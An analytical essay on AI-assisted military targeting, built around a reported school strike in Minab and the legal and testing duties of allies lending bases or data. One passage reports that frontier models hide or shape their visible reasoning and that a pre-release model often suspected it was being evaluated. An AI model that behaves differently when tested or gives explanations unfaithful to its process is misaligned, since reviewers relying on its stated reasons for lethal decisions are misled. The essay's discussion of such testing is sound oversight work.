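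There is good evidence that a model helped rank targets, but much less about its accuracy. Most of what is known about that comes from one strike. On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 175, including about 120 children.

The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base and gained bright paint and playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target, according to Just Security. Bloomberg, citing unnamed officials, reported that a Pentagon inquiry into the reasons for this found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database,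 according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had helped shorten much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams, which check for civilians near a target, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

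Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. They have a point, because the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and this was a fixed site already on file. But their view is compatible with Bloomberg's account. People left the wrong label in the database, and others trusted a fast system to catch mistakes it wasn't designed to catch.

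The public record may not improve much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to discuss whether AI had a role in the strike. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither formally released the inquiry's findings nor directly accepted blame. A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding the White House dismissed.

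Faster targeting can multiply the effect of an old mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that one target file in 200 has an outdated label. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every second day. At 1,000 a day it will hit about five wrong ones daily, even though the files are no less accurate. If an analyst needs two hours to compare a file with recent images, checking 1,000 files takes 2,000 hours, or 250 analysts on eight-hour shifts. At five minutes a file, ten or eleven analysts are enough, but they will see much less.

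### When an ally supplies the base, the data or an officer

Britain did not take part in the American strikes on Iran, but it provided bases for some of them. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, first refused but agreed on 1 March to let American aircraft use RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean to strike Iranian missile facilities, for a "specific and limited defensive purpose". On 20 March the government extended the permission to missile sites that threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*. Andy Burnham kept the policy when he became prime minister, as The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran* reports.

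On the first day, the UK Government (2026) published a summary of its legal position. It explains why force against Iranian missile sites was lawful self-defence of Britain's partners in the region. It does not cover how American forces would choose individual targets or avoid civilians, which is governed by a separate body of law.

Human Rights Watch (2026) raised that gap with the attorney general in a letter three weeks later. It asked whether Britain helped to select or verify targets, whether it monitored the results, and what American conduct would make it withdraw access to the bases. It also raised the role of AI in choosing targets. The foreign secretary had already responded to similar questions by referring to "longstanding operational arrangements" with allies. As far as Human Rights Watch understood, the Minab strike did not use a British base.

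Britain's limit on the type of target is a real safeguard, though Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that the line between defensive and offensive action is realistic in a theatre of war. The limit also does not address the kind of mistake made at Minab, because a school that a database wrongly lists as a missile store is a permitted target.

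Whether Britain would share the legal blame depends largely on what it knew. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a widely accepted statement of international law, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit an unlawful act. This gives an ally a reason not to ask how a model ranks targets, because ignorance could be a defence.

Human Rights Watch argues that this defence is not open to Britain. The Geneva Conventions oblige their members to "ensure respect" for the law of war, which Human Rights Watch reads as a duty to influence a partner whenever violations are foreseeable. Britain had already set conditions on the bases, so it evidently had influence. The British government does not accept that the conventions impose such a duty regarding other states' conduct. On the narrower question of wilful ignorance, governments have reason to be wary of the European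 court, which in 2014 held Poland responsible for the CIA's secret detention of two men on Polish soil, although Americans ran the site. That case is an imperfect comparison for an air strike on Iran, because the victims would not be inside Britain.

The risks of sharing data are harder to see than those of lending a runway. A Dutch report about a truck convoy might enter an American platform, influence a ranking and contribute to a strike without anyone in The Hague hearing of it. An ally can best protect itself by attaching conditions before it shares data, and it can also stop sharing altogether. Human Rights Watch cites reports that in late 2025 Britain paused some intelligence-sharing on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it feared American forces would use the information in unlawful strikes.

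In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the secondary explosion killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too much on American information about the target. No AI model was involved, but if one had ranked the factory as a target, the Dutch pilots and planners would have been one step further from the evidence.

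Coalitions often have an older safeguard, a "red card holder" from each country who can keep that country's forces out of a strike its law forbids. This can still work when strikes come faster if the officer checks only those in which his country takes part. If the coalition hits 1,000 targets a day and his country contributes to 100, spending ten minutes on each takes about 17 hours, or three people's work. But they need to see the evidence behind the model's ranking of each target, and some of it may be marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals). A red card holder who can see only the ranking should refuse more often, and his government should tell the Americans so in advance.

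### What allies can test

A legal reviewer needs to know how often a system fails and under what conditions. An ally that can query the system and record its answers can learn much of this without American help. It could take 500 old target files, change 50 so that a school or clinic appears as a barracks, and count how many of those the software flags. Such a test would have been directly relevant to Minab.

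Testing for rare errors takes many more files. If a system makes a certain mistake one time in 100, the chance that it passes 300 tests without making that mistake is about 5 per cent (0.99 to the 300th power). So 300 clean tests give reasonable confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, the ally would need about 3,000. For a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day, a 1 per cent error rate means ten mistakes a day, so a reviewer needs the larger test before approving targeting software. She would need to repeat it for each new version of the model, and the results hold only for conditions like those in the test files.

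Britain's AI Security Institute is the most capable public testing body among the allies. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for weaknesses in their safeguards, which helps a ministry judge whether an adversary could misuse a model or prompt it to ignore its restrictions. The institute tests general-purpose models, not the military platforms around them, so its work does not establish whether a model can tell a school from a barracks. It also depends on developers for early access, which it did not get for Mythos 5.1.

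NATO created its Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to help allies apply the Principles of Responsible Use. The allies nominate the board's members, and one of its first tasks was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The board is advisory and cannot stop a government, or NATO's own agency, from buying a system. It could help most by getting all the allies to use the same test files and the same method. Estonia could then rely on tests that Norway had run, and a small country would not need its own testing institute.

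A test is also only as good as the match between a model's behaviour in the test and in use, which is getting harder to establish. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, the written steps a reviewer can read. They are also better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. In 96 per cent of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

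For an ally, this weakens the value of a model's explanation more than the value of its score. A ministry might accept a model's written reasons for ranking one target above another as meeting NATO's principle of explainability. If those reasons do not reflect how the model reached the ranking, an officer would do better to check the sources herself than to rely on them, starting with the date of the latest image. An ally can also reduce the risk that a model recognises a test by mixing test files into ordinary work, so that neither the model nor the staff can easily tell them apart.

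### Whether to agree on limits first

Some governments and campaigners want the allies to agree on limits before they use these models for targeting, partly because checks are easier to introduce early. A force that has not yet bought a system can demand logs, tests and human checks as a condition of buying. Once staff have worked at the system's speed for two years, a commander who slows down for a check may leave allied forces exposed, so the check is hard to add by then. Supporters of early limits can also point out that Washington is loosening its own rules, and that allies who adopt the systems now will be working under whatever American doctrine comes next.

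The counterargument is that delay also kills people. A headquarters that takes hours to find an enemy missile launcher gives it time to fire, and people in the target area can die as a result. The Pentagon made a version of this argument in the Anthropic case, and the appeals court accepted it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads American special operations, told a conference that he could see AI determining targets in future, but that people must first be confident it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press.

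Minab gives some support to those who want faster adoption. Semafor, citing Reuters, notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A program that compared each target with such listings and with recent images could have warned the staff. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. A ban on AI in targeting would rule out that feature along with the ranking.

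The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds, because the main danger comes from using AI to produce targets faster than people can check them. An ally could adopt the checking tools at once and hold back the ranking tools until it had tested them. This would slow it somewhat in the first weeks of a war, and a country under attack might reasonably decide not to wait. A country lending bases or data to someone else's campaign is under less pressure and has less excuse for skipping the tests.

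Britain also does not have to wait for a treaty or for Washington's agreement. It set its own terms for Fairford and Diego Garcia, and the Americans accepted them. It could add a requirement that an analyst compare the target file with an image from the past month before every strike from those bases, and that Britain receive the record. The same check on every American target would very probably have revealed the school at Minab, whose walls and playground had been visible from space for years.
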